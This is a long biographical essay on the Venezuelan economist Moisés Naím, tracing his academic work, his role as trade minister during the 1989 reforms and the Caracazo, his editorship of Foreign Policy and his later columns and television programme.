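# Moisés Naím: career, books and public views

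## Education and academic work in Caracas

Moisés Naím (born 5 July 1952) is a Venezuelan political economist and writer, and a distinguished fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington. He ran a business school in Caracas, served as Venezuela's trade minister and edited the magazine *Foreign Policy* for fourteen years. Readers outside Venezuela mostly know him through his syndicated column or *The End of Power* (2013), a New York Times bestseller according to his Carnegie profile. In a *Letras Libres* article collected on Naím's website under *Otros Medios*, Ricardo Dudda ranks him among the most important Latin American intellectuals and describes his focus as global. Naím's academic work before 1989 was much more local in focus.

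### Venezuela before 1989

American, British and Dutch companies signed Venezuela's first oil contracts in 1917. By 1950, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, income per head was $1,019, the highest in Latin America. It was more than twice Chile's $484 and about two fifths of the United States' $2,538. Cato cautions that this average hid large differences between the middle and upper classes of Caracas, who did well out of oil, and the urban poor and most country people, who lived far worse. It adds that the bureaucracy already employed 15 percent of the labour force. The dictatorship of General Marcos Pérez Jiménez fell in 1958, and the two main parties, Acción Democrática and COPEI, then built a system of elected government based on accommodation among politicians, business and the army. The state nationalized the oil industry in 1976.

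Outside oil, governments shielded domestic producers from foreign competition with tariffs, import licences and bans. *Lessons from Economic Reform in the Venezuelan Democracy* (1998) treats Venezuela as the counterexample to an argument that such protectionism should be hard to combine with democracy. The sociologist Carlos Waisman reasoned that when firms and unions draw much of their income from privileges guaranteed by the state, they get trapped in fights that one side can win only at the other's expense. Democracy and a closed economy lasted together in Venezuela because governments gave the groups that protection had created a place in the state bodies where officials made policy. This kept the peace, but it presumably also meant that anyone who wanted to lower a tariff had to overcome opposition from the groups it protected.

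Venezuela ran short of money in the early 1980s. The economist Gustavo Escobar, whose account Diego Abente of Miami University summarizes in the review essay *Venezuelan Democracy Revisited*, blamed falling oil prices, high world interest rates and the policies of Luis Herrera Campins's government. Officials had decided that the economy was overheated and tightened the money supply. Credit grew scarce, so Venezuelans borrowed abroad. The government also held interest rates on deposits below those in other countries, so savers moved their money out. They continued after the government freed the rates in 1981, because they distrusted a policy that kept changing. About eight billion dollars left the country. With the oil market also in glut, the government imposed exchange controls and devalued the bolívar in February 1983, on a day Venezuelans still call Black Friday (*viernes negro*).

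### MIT and the control of foreign companies

Naím was born in Tripoli. He told the Peruvian newspaper El Comercio (2017) that he was three when his family left and settled in Venezuela, and that he is Venezuelan "for all practical purposes". He took his first degree at the Universidad Metropolitana in Caracas, then earned a master's degree and, in the late 1970s, a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

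His dissertation, *The Political Economy of Regulating Multinational Corporations*, dealt with how a government controls companies whose owners, capital and technology are in another country, a problem then close to the centre of Latin American politics. Its title places the problem in political economy, the study of how politics and economic interests shape each other. In 1969 several Andean countries had signed an agreement on economic integration, which Venezuela joined through an accord signed in Lima in February 1973. The group's Decision 24 was a common code for foreign investment and for technology transfer, the terms on which foreign firms supply know-how to local ones. It took precedence over the member states' own laws. Venezuela's regulations under it reserved some sectors for national companies and barred new direct foreign investment in them.

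Much of the intellectual case for such controls came from dependency theory (*dependencia*), the view that poor countries stay poor largely because of the terms of their ties to rich ones. *Consumption of Dependency Theory in the United States* traces its beginnings to economists in and around ECLA, the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America. Raúl Prebisch, Celso Furtado and others had attacked the orthodox advice that the region should export farm goods, in which it had a comparative advantage, and leave industry to others. A younger group, partly inside ECLA, then criticised these economists' own programme and asked, for instance, who in Chile had gained from technical progress. *The New Utopianism*, a paper from the Wilson Center in Washington, describes the resulting literature as among the most influential writing on Third World development in its decade. On the policy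 side, Charles Kennedy concludes in an article published by the UN's trade and development body that political reactions against external dependency explain the wave of expropriations in the 1970s.

Naím expressed reservations about this literature in *Ideology, Dependencia and the Control of Multinational Corporations*, a study of Venezuelan policy on foreign investment and technology transfer that MIT's Sloan School of Management issued as a working paper in 1977. In a passage that the bookseller Blackwell's reprints, he complained that many writers on the Andean scheme applied a theoretical model to the situation and assumed that they could then deduce the right policy. He granted that their research identified some of the theoretical problems, but said it dealt with the formal and explicit side of the scheme and repeatedly left out "the informal and implicit inputs", some of which often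 influenced the outcome more than formal policy did.

If Naím was right, dependency theory could explain very well why Venezuela wanted a strict code for multinationals and still be a poor guide to the code's effects. A critic who predicted ruin from the text of Decision 24 would also be overlooking enforcement. The effect of a rule requiring the state to approve every technology contract, for example, depends on whether the approving office has people who can judge what the technology is worth, and on who lobbies them while they decide. Any account of the policy should therefore include the state's capacity to enforce its rules, since a stricter rule may achieve less than a lax one that officials can apply.

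### IESA

Naím took these interests back to Caracas and to the Instituto de Estudios Superiores de Administración (IESA), a private non-profit business school founded in 1965. The school relied largely on private support. Sumando Negocios reported that at the school's sixtieth anniversary its founder, Frank Briceño, praised the people, companies and institutions that had helped to maintain the campus. According to the same report, IESA has trained more than 228,000 professionals. It is usually considered the country's leading business school, and its publishing house released most of Naím's early books.

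Naím taught business strategy and industrial economics, the study of how firms compete and how market structure affects them. He was the school's dean from 1979 to 1986.

Like the working paper, his publications from these years extend from foreign companies to the Venezuelan economy as a whole. In 1980 he published an introduction to policy analysis in Venezuela with J. A. Gil and A. Romero, and in 1981 *Competencia y regulación*, on competition and regulation as alternatives for the economy, with A. Francés and M. T. Tello. *Multinacionales: la economía política de las inversiones extranjeras* (1982), which the reference entry *Naím, Moisés* lists first among his writings, returned to the subject of his doctorate. In 1989 he published a book on the management of Venezuelan companies, and President Carlos Andrés Pérez brought him and other IESA academics into his cabinet.

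### *El caso Venezuela: una ilusión de armonía*

Naím made his name in Venezuela with a collective work, *El caso Venezuela: una ilusión de armonía* ("The Venezuelan case: an illusion of harmony"), which he directed with the sociologist Ramón Piñango. IESA published the 579-page book in 1984, a year after the devaluation. The first edition phrased the subtitle as a question. The contributors covered a wide range of subjects, including oil, unions, military theory, the press, geography and changes in the national character.

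Abente, who reviewed the volume in the twenty-ninth year of Venezuelan democracy, valued it most for refuting clichés, and several chapters go against what a reader might expect from a business school. Janet Kelly de Escobar disputed the belief that a bloated state sector was taking over the economy. The commonly quoted total of some 390 state enterprises included universities and foundations as well as steelworks. Counting the nationalized oil industry, state enterprises' share of national output rose from 3.2 percent in 1970 to 29.4 percent in 1982, but the 1982 share was only 7.2 percent without oil. She also found no solid evidence that the enterprises were inefficient, since many of those running deficits existed to hand out subsidies. Gustavo Prieto Cohen similarly disputed the common view among Venezuelans that oil had harmed farming. Farm output had grown by 5.8 percent a year in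 the 1960s, against 3.5 percent in middle-income countries generally. The country imported nearly half its food, but it had already imported up to 30 percent in 1950, and its population had since become much larger and richer.

Although the book established Naím as a critic of the Venezuelan model, its chapter by the Chilean economist Sergio Bitar was cautious about abandoning protectionism. Venezuela could open its markets as Argentina and Chile had done in the late 1970s, but Bitar thought this would virtually dismantle local industry. He considered it more viable to lower tariffs gradually while supporting sectors where the country had a real advantage, such as agribusiness and energy-related industry, until they could export.

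Naím and Piñango wrote the closing essay, which contains the argument that people remember. They argued that for twenty-five years Venezuelan politics had rested on the premises that everything was possible and that there was enough money to meet almost any demand. Governments therefore rarely had to refuse anyone. They set up one agency after another and pursued many goals at once, some of them contradictory, with little sense of what was feasible and even less of what should come first.

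The editors argued that oil wealth made the disorder affordable but did not cause it. They blamed an obsession with avoiding conflict, which they called the "missing link" of Venezuelan politics. Setting priorities means telling some group that it comes second, and that group will fight. Venezuelan leaders remembered the dictatorship and feared that their young democracy would not survive an open fight, so they paid all sides and postponed the choice. The harmony was an illusion because the spending hid disagreements that were still there.

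Thirty years later, Piñango gave a slightly different account in an interview with the magazine Prodavinci, which Caracas Chronicles' *An illusion of harmony, but without the harmony* (2014) quotes at length. He recalled the unspoken rule of the time: there is enough for everything and everything is possible, so let us avoid conflict. In this account the habit of avoiding conflict came from abundance, whereas the 1984 essay attributes it to fear. Scarcity ought to end the habit if the later account is right, but the essay's explanation implies that leaders will keep avoiding choices even after they run out of money to do so.

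Abente thought the essay intelligent but overstated. His best objection is that the first fifteen years of democracy, which were the hardest, passed without exceptional oil revenues. This weakens any version of the thesis in which oil explains everything. It is less damaging to the version Naím and Piñango published, because the memory of dictatorship was freshest in those years. Abente also pointed out that Venezuelans had fought real political battles over tax reforms in 1966, 1970 and 1978 and over joining regional trade schemes. He suggested that "excessive compromise" in handling conflicts described the country better than avoidance of them. This seems a fair correction, though the editors could have accepted it without changing much of their argument.

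Abente was most critical of the essay's complaints about institutions. Naím and Piñango had written of "muchos corruptos, pocos líderes" (many corrupt people, few leaders) and had criticized the courts, the press and the congress. Abente answered that congresses are politicized everywhere, that corruption in Venezuela was no worse than in many developed nations, and that almost three decades of unbroken democracy were evidence of skilled leadership. He also described the economy as relatively healthy and the oil industry as well managed. His view was defensible as a comparison with other countries of the 1980s, but it has held up much worse than the essay as a judgment of how much strain the institutions could take.

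In Venezuela, the phrase is remembered better than the book's details. Caracas Chronicles considers that few books have influenced the country's public debate as much, and describes this one as a warning from young, then unknown academics while times were still good. That slightly overstates how early the warning came. The book appeared after Black Friday, so Naím and Piñango were explaining a crisis at least as much as predicting one.

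### Returning to the argument

Naím later criticized the closed economy more sharply than Bitar's chapter did. In *The Venezuelan Story* (2001), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that the country's problem was "not too much globalization but too little". He was disputing foreign commentators, who by then were citing Venezuela as an early sign of a worldwide backlash against market reform and globalization.

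Naím returned to the book in 2015, when IESA held a public conversation to mark thirty-one years since its publication. Hugo Chávez had governed from 1999 until his death in 2013, and the economy was now in recession under his successor, Nicolás Maduro. According to El Venezolano Houston's *Moisés Naím explica la crisis de Venezuela*, Naím described Chávez as an extraordinary politician who had come to power with two blank cheques, one from Venezuelan society and one from the oil market. This description applies the book's 1984 argument to Chávez, who had so much money and goodwill that he, too, did not have to choose. Naím asked his audience to imagine what someone equally talented, with different economic ideas and a more democratic temperament, might have built.

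Other parts of the talk departed from the book. In 1984 he and Piñango had blamed a whole political culture. In 2015 he accused a particular government of looting the country with its Cuban partners, and he attributed corruption on what he called a galactic scale to the disappearance of checks and balances. He had once worried that Venezuelans were too anxious to keep the peace, but he now said that recovery would be very difficult until they could again work together to find solutions. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because he also asked for clean elections and courts that people could trust, which let a country have conflicts and survive them. He said that there were no three magic measures and that the country would have to do many things well for a long time.

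## Minister in Venezuela and executive director at the World Bank

Carlos Andrés Pérez had governed Venezuela from 1974 to 1979, when oil money was plentiful, and many who elected him again in December 1988 expected that prosperity to return. By then he was listening to economists who thought it could not. One of them, Miguel Rodríguez, had returned from Yale with a doctorate and joined IESA in January 1984. That year he published a newspaper article on the myths and realities of the foreign debt. Pérez noticed the article and contacted him. When Pérez took office in February 1989, Rodríguez became planning minister and Naím, who was thirty-six, became minister of Fomento. English-language sources translate the ministry's name as Trade and Industry, Industry or Development.

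Venezuelans called these academics the "IESA Boys", an allusion to the Chicago Boys, the economists who had opened Chile's economy under Augusto Pinochet. The playwright Ibsen Martínez recalls in *A Sunday Lunch in March* (2016) that the kinder critics dismissed them as "muchachos bien, carentes de burdel", roughly well-bred boys who had never seen a brothel, and admits he joined in. The cabinet also included party veterans and a serving general, but Pérez had given so many posts to outsiders that his own party, Acción Democrática, had little stake in defending the academics' programme.

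As trade minister, Naím was well placed to see how protectionism worked. According to the *Memorandum on Foreign Trade Régime* (1989), which the Venezuelan government prepared when it applied to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade ministry made industrial policy, granted import licences and tariff exemptions, and set quotas. The Ministry of Finance ran the customs service and held the legal power to change tariff rates. The planning office, Cordiplan, fitted trade policy into the government's overall strategy, while the foreign ministry coordinated trade and integration policy. Before the reform, tariffs averaged 37 percent, but importers actually paid only 8 percent, because officials could cut a bill by 5 to 100 percent. What a company paid therefore depended heavily on which officials it could persuade, many of whom now worked for Naím.

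### The package of February 1989

The new government had very little money. Jaime Lusinchi, Pérez's predecessor, had kept spending after oil prices collapsed in 1986 and had controlled the prices of hundreds of products, from milk to funerals. According to Caracas Chronicles' *The Economic Crisis Before the Storm* (2016), foreign reserves excluding gold were about $6.6 billion. Subtracting $6.3 billion in overdue import bills and private foreign debts left some $300 million, and the state owed another $4 billion that year. Naím later wrote that officials had been told to behave throughout 1988 as if they were having an x-ray: "don't move, hold your breath, and wait for the election."

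The same article gives a record budget deficit of 9.4 percent of GDP, while a United Nations survey for 1988 gives 3 percent. The figures probably differ because they count different parts of a very large public sector. In both accounts, the government's finances were deteriorating.

Pérez announced the programme known in Venezuela as *El Gran Viraje* (the great turn) on 16 February. It was in the plan for government his campaign had published, but most Venezuelans had not read the plan, as Caracas Chronicles' *30 Years Ago, Venezuela Exploded* (2019) points out, and the speech surprised them.

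Since 1983 the state had sold dollars at several prices, with cheaper dollars for favoured imports. Importers who expected a devaluation after the election spent 1988 buying goods with cheap dollars and storing them until they could charge more. Pérez replaced the official rates with a single floating one and let anyone buy foreign currency and send it abroad. That ended this profiteering, but it also raised the price of everything previously imported at the favoured rate.

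The government also stopped setting most prices. It kept controls on a "basic basket" of seventeen items, including rice, powdered milk, essential medicines and bus travel, which made up about 15 percent of low-income consumers' spending. The central bank raised interest rates, which had been far below inflation. State companies charged more for fuel, steel and aluminium, and the government began updating electricity and telephone charges.

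Controlled prices had subsidized rich and poor alike, and the government planned to give help directly to those who needed it instead. Prices went up in early 1989, but in September the government was still describing the shift to direct help partly in the future tense. The political scientist Javier Corrales, in a list that Naím later quoted, dates direct subsidies to vulnerable groups to 1990–1992.

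### The Caracazo

On 27 February, eleven days after the speech, higher petrol prices and bus fares set off protests in and around Caracas. The protests turned into four days of looting and repression known as the Caracazo. According to a case summary from Loyola Law School, part of the Metropolitan Police was on strike, so the defence minister assembled a force of mostly seventeen- and eighteen-year-old soldiers. The government suspended several constitutional guarantees on 28 February and did not restore them for twenty-three days.

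The official death toll of the Caracazo is 276, but the true total is uncertain because the authorities put an unknown number of bodies in mass graves. Some unofficial estimates run into the thousands. The human rights organization PROVEA found that most of the dead had high-calibre bullet wounds above the waist and died at night, during the curfew, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Annotated 1989 PROVEA Report* (2016). Victims' relatives told PROVEA that soldiers had answered a few snipers by firing indiscriminately at houses and blocks of flats. Venezuela later accepted responsibility before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, according to the legal organization CEJIL. The Spanish news agency EFE reported in *El Caracazo, un estallido social en Venezuela* that nobody was in prison for the killings 35 years later.

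Venezuelans on the left soon described the riots as a popular uprising against the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and free-market economics. Martínez disagrees. He calls the Caracazo a *jacquerie*, a leaderless revolt that spreads and then dies out. He recalls watching three pregnant women persuade policemen to pull the shutter off a jewellery workshop with a jeep and a cable, and remarks sarcastically that they were all devoted readers of Noam Chomsky. The anecdote doesn't settle much, since looters can have different motives from the people who first protested against the fares. Martínez was also a friend of Naím's, and the lunch in his title took place at Naím's house a month after the riots.

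The petrol and fare increases were part of the programme, so its designers bear some responsibility for the riots. But little else in it had affected daily life by 27 February. Shoppers had already put up with a year of queues, shortages and hoarding, and by Naím's figures the share of households in poverty had risen from 32 to 53 percent in the eight years before 1989. The trade reform, the part closest to Naím's ministry, did not begin until May.

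Critics have a stronger case against how Pérez handled the reforms. Caracas Chronicles' *Teodoro's Mission Impossible* (2018) accuses him of designing the package almost in secret and of not listening even after the riots. He raised electricity charges in April, and in May he assured the IMF that he was still committed to the reforms' original content and pace.

*Lessons from Economic Reform in the Venezuelan Democracy* makes the same behaviour look closer to a necessity. Business, unions and professional bodies held 190 of the 647 seats on the governing boards of state agencies, and Pérez could hardly have asked them to approve the end of their own protection. But he could still have explained his plans to voters during the election campaign.

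### Opening the market

On 16 May 1989 the Venezuelan government wrote to the World Bank promising to adjust trade policy gradually over 1989 and 1990, according to the Bank's trade policy loan agreement of October 1989. Decree 239 of 24 May set the rules for the trade reform. In June the Bank announced loans of $755 million for structural and trade reforms.

Tariffs had reached 135 percent. The government lowered the ceiling for manufactured goods to 80 percent in 1989 and 50 percent in March 1990, and scheduled yearly cuts to bring it to 20 percent by March 1993. The old schedule had also included fixed charges on 840 items, generally by weight, which could reach 940 percent of an item's value. The government abolished these charges for manufactured goods.

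The tariff figures understate how much power the ministry gave up. Any importer can pay a tariff, but bans and licences let officials keep foreign goods out entirely. The government lifted such restrictions on 1,899 items, about three quarters of the total. By June 1990, according to GATT's *Report of the Working Party on the Accession of Venezuela* (1990), bans and licences covered 15 percent of manufacturing output, down from 55 percent. Venezuela told GATT members that tariffs had replaced import licences in the steel industry, for example.

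The government gave some producers more time. It kept protecting agriculture and did not expect to start reform there until 1991. Companies that assembled cars, televisions and other goods from imported kits could import the kits duty-free until January 1991.

Venezuela joined GATT on 31 August 1990, according to its successor, the WTO. During the negotiations, the government had offered to bind its entire tariff schedule, which means promising other members not to raise any tariff above an agreed ceiling. Trading partners can bring claims against a country that breaks such a promise, so the offer would make the reform harder for a later government to undo. Naím left the ministry in 1990, and his successors handled the later stages.

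Venezuela's output fell sharply in 1989, after growing by 5.7 percent in 1988. Consumer prices rose by 85 percent, compared with 35.5 percent the year before. Country Studies' *Economic Policy* attributes part of the increase to what some economists call "correctionary inflation", in which prices that the state had held down jumped towards their market level once it stopped controlling them. Growth then averaged around 8 percent a year in the three years before 1993, according to ECLAC's *Venezuela* (1994), a United Nations survey. Some of this was recovery from the slump, and the Gulf crisis of 1990 helped by raising the price of oil.

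The budget remained the weak point. The government had planned a sales tax for 1990 to reduce its dependence on oil, but in June of that year a value-added tax was still only a proposal. In 1993 oil revenue fell again and the government cut spending. According to ECLAC, the economy went into recession, while the deficit kept people expecting inflation.

### From Caracas to Washington

Economic growth did not keep Pérez in office. Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez and other officers tried to overthrow him on 4 February 1992, and a second group of officers tried in November, but both attempts failed. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that Pérez could be tried on corruption charges, and Congress removed him from office. His successors avoided orthodox market policy until mid-1996.

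Naím was no longer in the cabinet by then. Georgetown University's biographical note lists him as a director of Venezuela's central bank and an executive director of the World Bank in the early 1990s. A president heads the central bank, and Naím sat on its board but never led it. The World Bank also has a president who manages it, while its executive directors form the resident board that approves loans and policies. Each executive director represents one country or a group of countries. The government in which Naím had served had borrowed from the World Bank for trade reform.

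### *Paper Tigers and Minotaurs*

The Carnegie Endowment published Naím's account of the reforms, *Paper Tigers and Minotaurs*, in 1993. Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who had advised Bolivia and Poland on market reform, wrote the introduction.

The paper tigers were the opponents the reformers had feared, chiefly the unions and the private sector, who objected loudly but could not stop the tariff cuts. The minotaurs, named after the monster in the Greek labyrinth, were dangers the reformers did not see until the reforms were under way. Among them were public institutions too weak to carry out what ministers announced. In a 2020 interview, Naím used the term more narrowly, to mean the armed forces. He said that nobody in the government had paid attention to them, and that politicians, intellectuals, journalists and businessmen also assumed soldiers no longer mattered in politics.

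The Caracazo supports Naím's point about institutions. A government with a working police force would have had less need to send teenage soldiers into the slums, and one that could find and pay poor families could have offered them money before petrol prices went up. Juan Carlos Navarro reaches a similar conclusion in the World Bank paper *Reversal of fortune*, where he attributes both the early success of the reforms and their later derailment to the government's weak capacity.

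However, this explanation is also convenient for a former minister, since it mostly blames the machinery of government rather than the plan. Naím had less reason than most to be surprised, because his 1977 working paper had stressed the informal side of policy. A cabinet that took this point seriously might have set up the direct subsidies before raising petrol prices, although its reserves were too low for it to wait long. Miriam Kornblith, a political scientist at the Universidad Central de Venezuela, recommended the book for rethinking "both the content and the process" of future reforms, which leaves open the possibility that the content also needed work.

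In his 2001 essay on Venezuela, Naím answered harsher critics of Pérez's reforms. As he described their view, Pérez had imposed the reforms from above in league with the IMF, the World Bank and the United States, and the resulting austerity, privatization and open markets had hurt the poor for the benefit of business and foreign investors. Naím replied that Venezuela had barely tried such policies, calling its reforms "modest, short-lived, clumsily executed and often reversed". He argued that every government since the early 1980s had attempted some reform but none had sustained it, because power had scattered among too many weak political actors.

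Naím's reply is persuasive on taxes, health and the state companies, which still badly needed reform in 2001. It is less persuasive on trade, his own field. Corrales's list, which Naím cites in support, includes "deep trade liberalization" from 1989 to 1993, and the government's cut in the top tariff from 135 to 50 percent in under a year was not a modest change.

A later defence, Caracas Chronicles' *El Gran Viraje, 25 years on* (2014), concedes that the timing was off and that social policy deserved more emphasis, but argues that twenty years of poor economic performance have proven Pérez right. That performance is evidence against the price and exchange controls that later governments brought back, but much weaker evidence about how Pérez's own programme would have done with more time.

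During this first period at Carnegie, Naím continued to study economic reform, now across Latin America. He distinguished a first stage, which a few ministers can carry out by decree, from a second stage, which requires building institutions that work. Venezuela's trade reform had followed the same pattern. The government could lower tariffs by decree, but Decree 239 also promised a modern customs service and a system for dealing with unfair foreign competition, which required trained inspectors and lawyers. In June 1990, when the top tariff was already at 50 percent, Venezuela's representative at GATT still described both as future work.

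## Editor, columnist, broadcaster and Carnegie fellow

Naím was still at the Carnegie Endowment in mid-1996 when it began looking for a new editor for its magazine, *Foreign Policy*. In his farewell column, he recalled first wondering whether the editor had to be an American citizen, which Carnegie did not require. Its president, Morton Abramowitz, had appointed a search committee, and applicants sent it a memo on the magazine's future. Naím described the process in Mediabistro's *Moises Naim on Three Straight National Magazine Award Nominations for Foreign Policy* (2007), saying he was surprised to reach the shortlist and got the job after "innumerable interviews". He edited the magazine for fourteen years.

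### From quarterly to bimonthly

The political scientist Samuel Huntington and Warren Demian Manshel founded *Foreign Policy* as a quarterly in 1970. Huntington wanted it to be "serious but not scholarly, lively but not glib", according to The Washington Post Company (2012), which later owned it. By the 1990s it had become more scholarly than that. Naím called the old version an academic journal, and Jessica Mathews, who followed Abramowitz as Carnegie's president, described it as a good professional journal that she and her colleagues wanted to open to a much wider readership.

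Naím relaunched *Foreign Policy* in 2000 as a full-colour magazine with six issues a year, in a new format by the designer David Herbick. He was betting that enough non-specialists understood that what happened "there" mattered "here", and vice versa. He told Mediabistro that he saw a gap between *Foreign Affairs*, the main American journal of long essays on diplomacy, and *The Economist*. In a statement from the Carnegie Endowment (2003), he said circulation had grown faster since the relaunch than at any other time in the magazine's 33 years. By 2008 circulation stood at 100,000, according to Newswatch's *Washington Post Co buys 'Foreign Policy' magazine* (2008).

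The magazine also began to publish annual country rankings with outside partners. In 2001 it started a Globalization Index with the consultancy A.T. Kearney. In 2005 it added the Failed States Index, for which the Fund for Peace, a Washington research group, scored countries on twelve indicators of instability. Rankings suited Naím's plans because newspapers almost anywhere could report how their own country had done. But countries whose troubles have little in common can end up side by side when they are ranked by a single total score. In 2009 the magazine added a list of the top 100 global thinkers. In his introduction to it, Naím asked why it included no Russians and argued that the absences were as revealing as the names.

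The number of foreign editions also grew. The Carnegie Endowment's *Foreign Policy Wins Magazine Industry's Highest Honor* (2003) lists seven, three in Spanish and one each in Arabic, Greek, Italian and Turkish. In 2007 Naím counted twelve editions in nine languages. Carnegie's 2008 list adds Russian, French, Korean, Portuguese, Bulgarian and Romanian but drops Greek, Italian and Turkish.

Naím also wrote a column for the magazine, called "Missing Links" according to the speakers' agency Performing Artistes. The title happens to resemble the phrase that he and Piñango had used in 1984 for Venezuela's avoidance of conflict. He liked unlikely comparisons. After the attacks of September 2001, he asked what al-Qaeda had in common with Amnesty International and Greenpeace. He answered that all three were loose networks of people with a single cause, which cheap travel and communication let them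 pursue worldwide. He added that the terrorists wanted to bring down Western civilization, while the campaigners wanted to improve it. The comparison helps show how a small group can operate across the world, but it does little to explain why anyone joins one.

In another column, Naím disputed the claim by the philosopher John Gray and other commentators that the attacks marked the end of globalization. He wrote that its death was one widely expected consequence that had "failed to materialize". He defended much the same position in his 2001 essay on Venezuela, but here he was writing about the whole world.

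### Prizes and scholarly depth

The American Society of Magazine Editors gave *Foreign Policy* its National Magazine Award for General Excellence in 2003, in a lower-circulation category. The judges called it "sophisticated enough for experts and accessible to concerned citizens". The magazine won again in 2007 and 2009, according to a company profile on village.do, and was a nominee in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The 2007 judges found it "always authoritative but never heavy-handed", according to Citizendium's *Foreign Policy (magazine)*.

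These awards are good evidence that Naím had made a well-edited magazine but weaker evidence of its scholarship, because the judges assess how well writing, reporting, editing and design work together. A political scientist could fairly object that short illustrated articles have little room for data or for answering rival explanations, and that the old quarterly had more.

Naím's comments on editing suggest how he would have replied. He told Mediabistro that the flood of information made people need "reliable guides" more than before. His hardest task as editor, he said, was to anticipate what the world would be talking about and add something readers could not find elsewhere. This is a reasonable defence, because scholars had other journals for long arguments, while general readers had few magazines devoted to world politics. But it means *Foreign Policy* under Naím was better at bringing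 research to new readers than at testing it.

### The sale and the website

The magazine was successful but unprofitable. According to Newswatch, a senior Carnegie official told the *Washington Post* that it lost $1.3 million a year, or about $13 for each copy of its circulation. The Washington Post Company bought it for an undisclosed sum, effective 30 September 2008. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Announces Sale of Foreign Policy Magazine to The Washington Post Company* (2008), Mathews said that the magazine now needed a commercial publisher, but did not mention the losses. She compared the sale to the departure of Carnegie's migration programme, which had outgrown Carnegie and become an independent institute in 2001.

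Naím stayed on as editor-in-chief. He said the buyer was "smartly bucking the trend" when too many newspapers and magazines were retreating from international news, according to the Frontline Club's *Foreign Policy bought by Washington Post*. The company made Susan Glasser, a former *Washington Post* editor and foreign correspondent, executive editor under him. She had spent the previous months advising its chairman, Donald Graham, on online news.

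Until then the website had been a supplement to the print magazine. Naím and his staff had started a blog, Passport, in 2006, and he said the following year that web traffic had nearly doubled in a few years. At the end of 2008 the site had one blog, about one web-only article a day and just under a million page views a month, Glasser writes in Nieman Reports' *Reporting From Faraway Places*. She and her colleagues built a new site in six weeks. On 5 January 2009 they added ten blogs, according to CJR's *A New Foreign Policy* (2009). The bloggers included the military reporter Thomas Ricks and the scholars Stephen Walt, Daniel Drezner and Marc Lynch. By the summer of 2010 the site had 11 million page views a month.

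The Carnegie Endowment (2010) counted the website's 1.2 million monthly visitors among the achievements of Naím's fourteen years. He was in charge during most of the growth, but Glasser recruited the bloggers and seems to have designed the strategy, so she probably deserves more of the credit. The print relaunch was much more clearly his own work. *Foreign Policy* no longer belonged to a think tank, but Glasser admitted that its site still depended on universities, think tanks and other news organizations, which paid the salaries of some of its writers.

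Carnegie announced in April 2010 that Naím was coming back, and Glasser succeeded him as editor-in-chief. Naím left the magazine in June. Glasser called him "a true visionary who imagined a great magazine" and said he had then created it.

### Back at Carnegie

Naím returned to the Carnegie Endowment in August 2010 as a senior associate in its International Economics Program, where his colleagues included Uri Dadush. The programme was then studying the global financial crisis and the growing importance of developing countries in the world economy. His brief covered trade, investment, economic reform and multilateral organizations, most of which he had dealt with as a minister or at the World Bank.

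He became a distinguished fellow between 2013 and January 2015 and still holds that title. An ExpertFile profile that mentions his 2013 book still lists him as a senior associate, while the blog Pax on Both Houses uses the new title in January 2015. According to his Carnegie Endowment profile, he has also taught at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington.

### The column in *El País*

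By this time Naím was probably better known to Spanish-speaking readers as a columnist than as an editor. *El País*, Spain's leading newspaper, was already running his articles regularly before Carnegie sold *Foreign Policy*, according to Penguin Random House's author biography, *Moises Naim*. By 2010 his column appeared there every Sunday, and more than forty newspapers around the world reprinted it. In Italy he wrote for *Il Sole 24 Ore* and later for *La Repubblica*. The World Economic Forum describes him as chief international columnist of both *El País* and *La Repubblica*. Within about two years, his column, "The Global Observer", covered subjects as varied as mental illness, the dictionary's word of the year, internet cables and a new space race.

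He often started from a striking number. In a 2023 column on climate change, Naím put the cost of avoiding its worst effects at $2.4 trillion a year and wrote that nobody knew how to raise the money. The next year, in "Guns or butter?", he reported that governments had spent over $2.4 trillion on their armed forces in 2023. Together, the two columns make a better argument than either does alone, because they show that governments can find money on this scale when they feel threatened.

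He also continued to pair unlikely subjects. "Bibi, AMLO and Freedom" compares Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel with Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico, who had little in common ideologically. Naím argued that both were trying to change their countries' politics by profoundly undemocratic means. Such comparisons draw attention to what leaders do to courts and electoral bodies, whatever they say they believe. But a column leaves little space to show that the two cases are similar in seriousness as well as method, and a reader who knows only one of the countries has to trust Naím's account of the other.

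His judgments became harsher in 2024. When a New York jury convicted Donald Trump of falsifying business records, Naím wrote in *Columnas* that the case put the United States on the road to anarchy, largely because Trump was attacking the courts and the law to stay out of prison and return to the presidency. At the end of that year, he pointed out that governing parties had lost vote share in every election in the developed world, which he said had never happened before. He thought voters were moving to the extremes less because of ideology than because they viscerally rejected anyone who had held power. This explanation fits the breadth of the losses, although high inflation in the preceding years could account for much of the anger.

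Naím's column in *El País* appears to have ended at about that time. His website credits his articles to the newspaper until around the end of 2024. Later articles there name no newspaper, but some match pieces published elsewhere. In February 2025, Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers, published his argument that American politicians and lobbies would largely decide Venezuela's future. In July 2025, the Italian online newspaper *Linkiesta* published his article on the Arctic as a small-scale version of world rivalries.

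Naím now writes fairly regularly for *Linkiesta*, which published his articles on artificial intelligence and energy sources in October 2025, on the diplomacy of liquefied natural gas in January 2026, on energy resilience in April and on energy security and the space race in July. HBG Academic's *Moises Naim*, a recent publisher's biography, still mentions a column syndicated to dozens of publications. His subjects have narrowed, at least in Italy, where most of his recent articles are about energy or climate.

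### *Efecto Naím*

Naím also directs and presents *Efecto Naím* ("the Naím effect"), a weekly Spanish-language television programme on international affairs. It combines short illustrated reports on world trends with interviews, and airs on the news channel NTN24 and the satellite service DirecTV. Biographies differ on when it started. The Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington policy institute of which he is a member, gives 2011, while Naím's own website gives 2012, which is better supported. Some sources give 2013, which is impossible because the programme's website has an interview dated 1 April 2012.

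That interview was with James McGann, who ranked the world's think tanks. That month Naím also talked to the American senator Marco Rubio about drugs, democracy and immigration at the Summit of the Americas in Cartagena. In 2017 he interviewed Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google who was taking almost 150 pills a day and expected a form of immortality to be possible by 2045.

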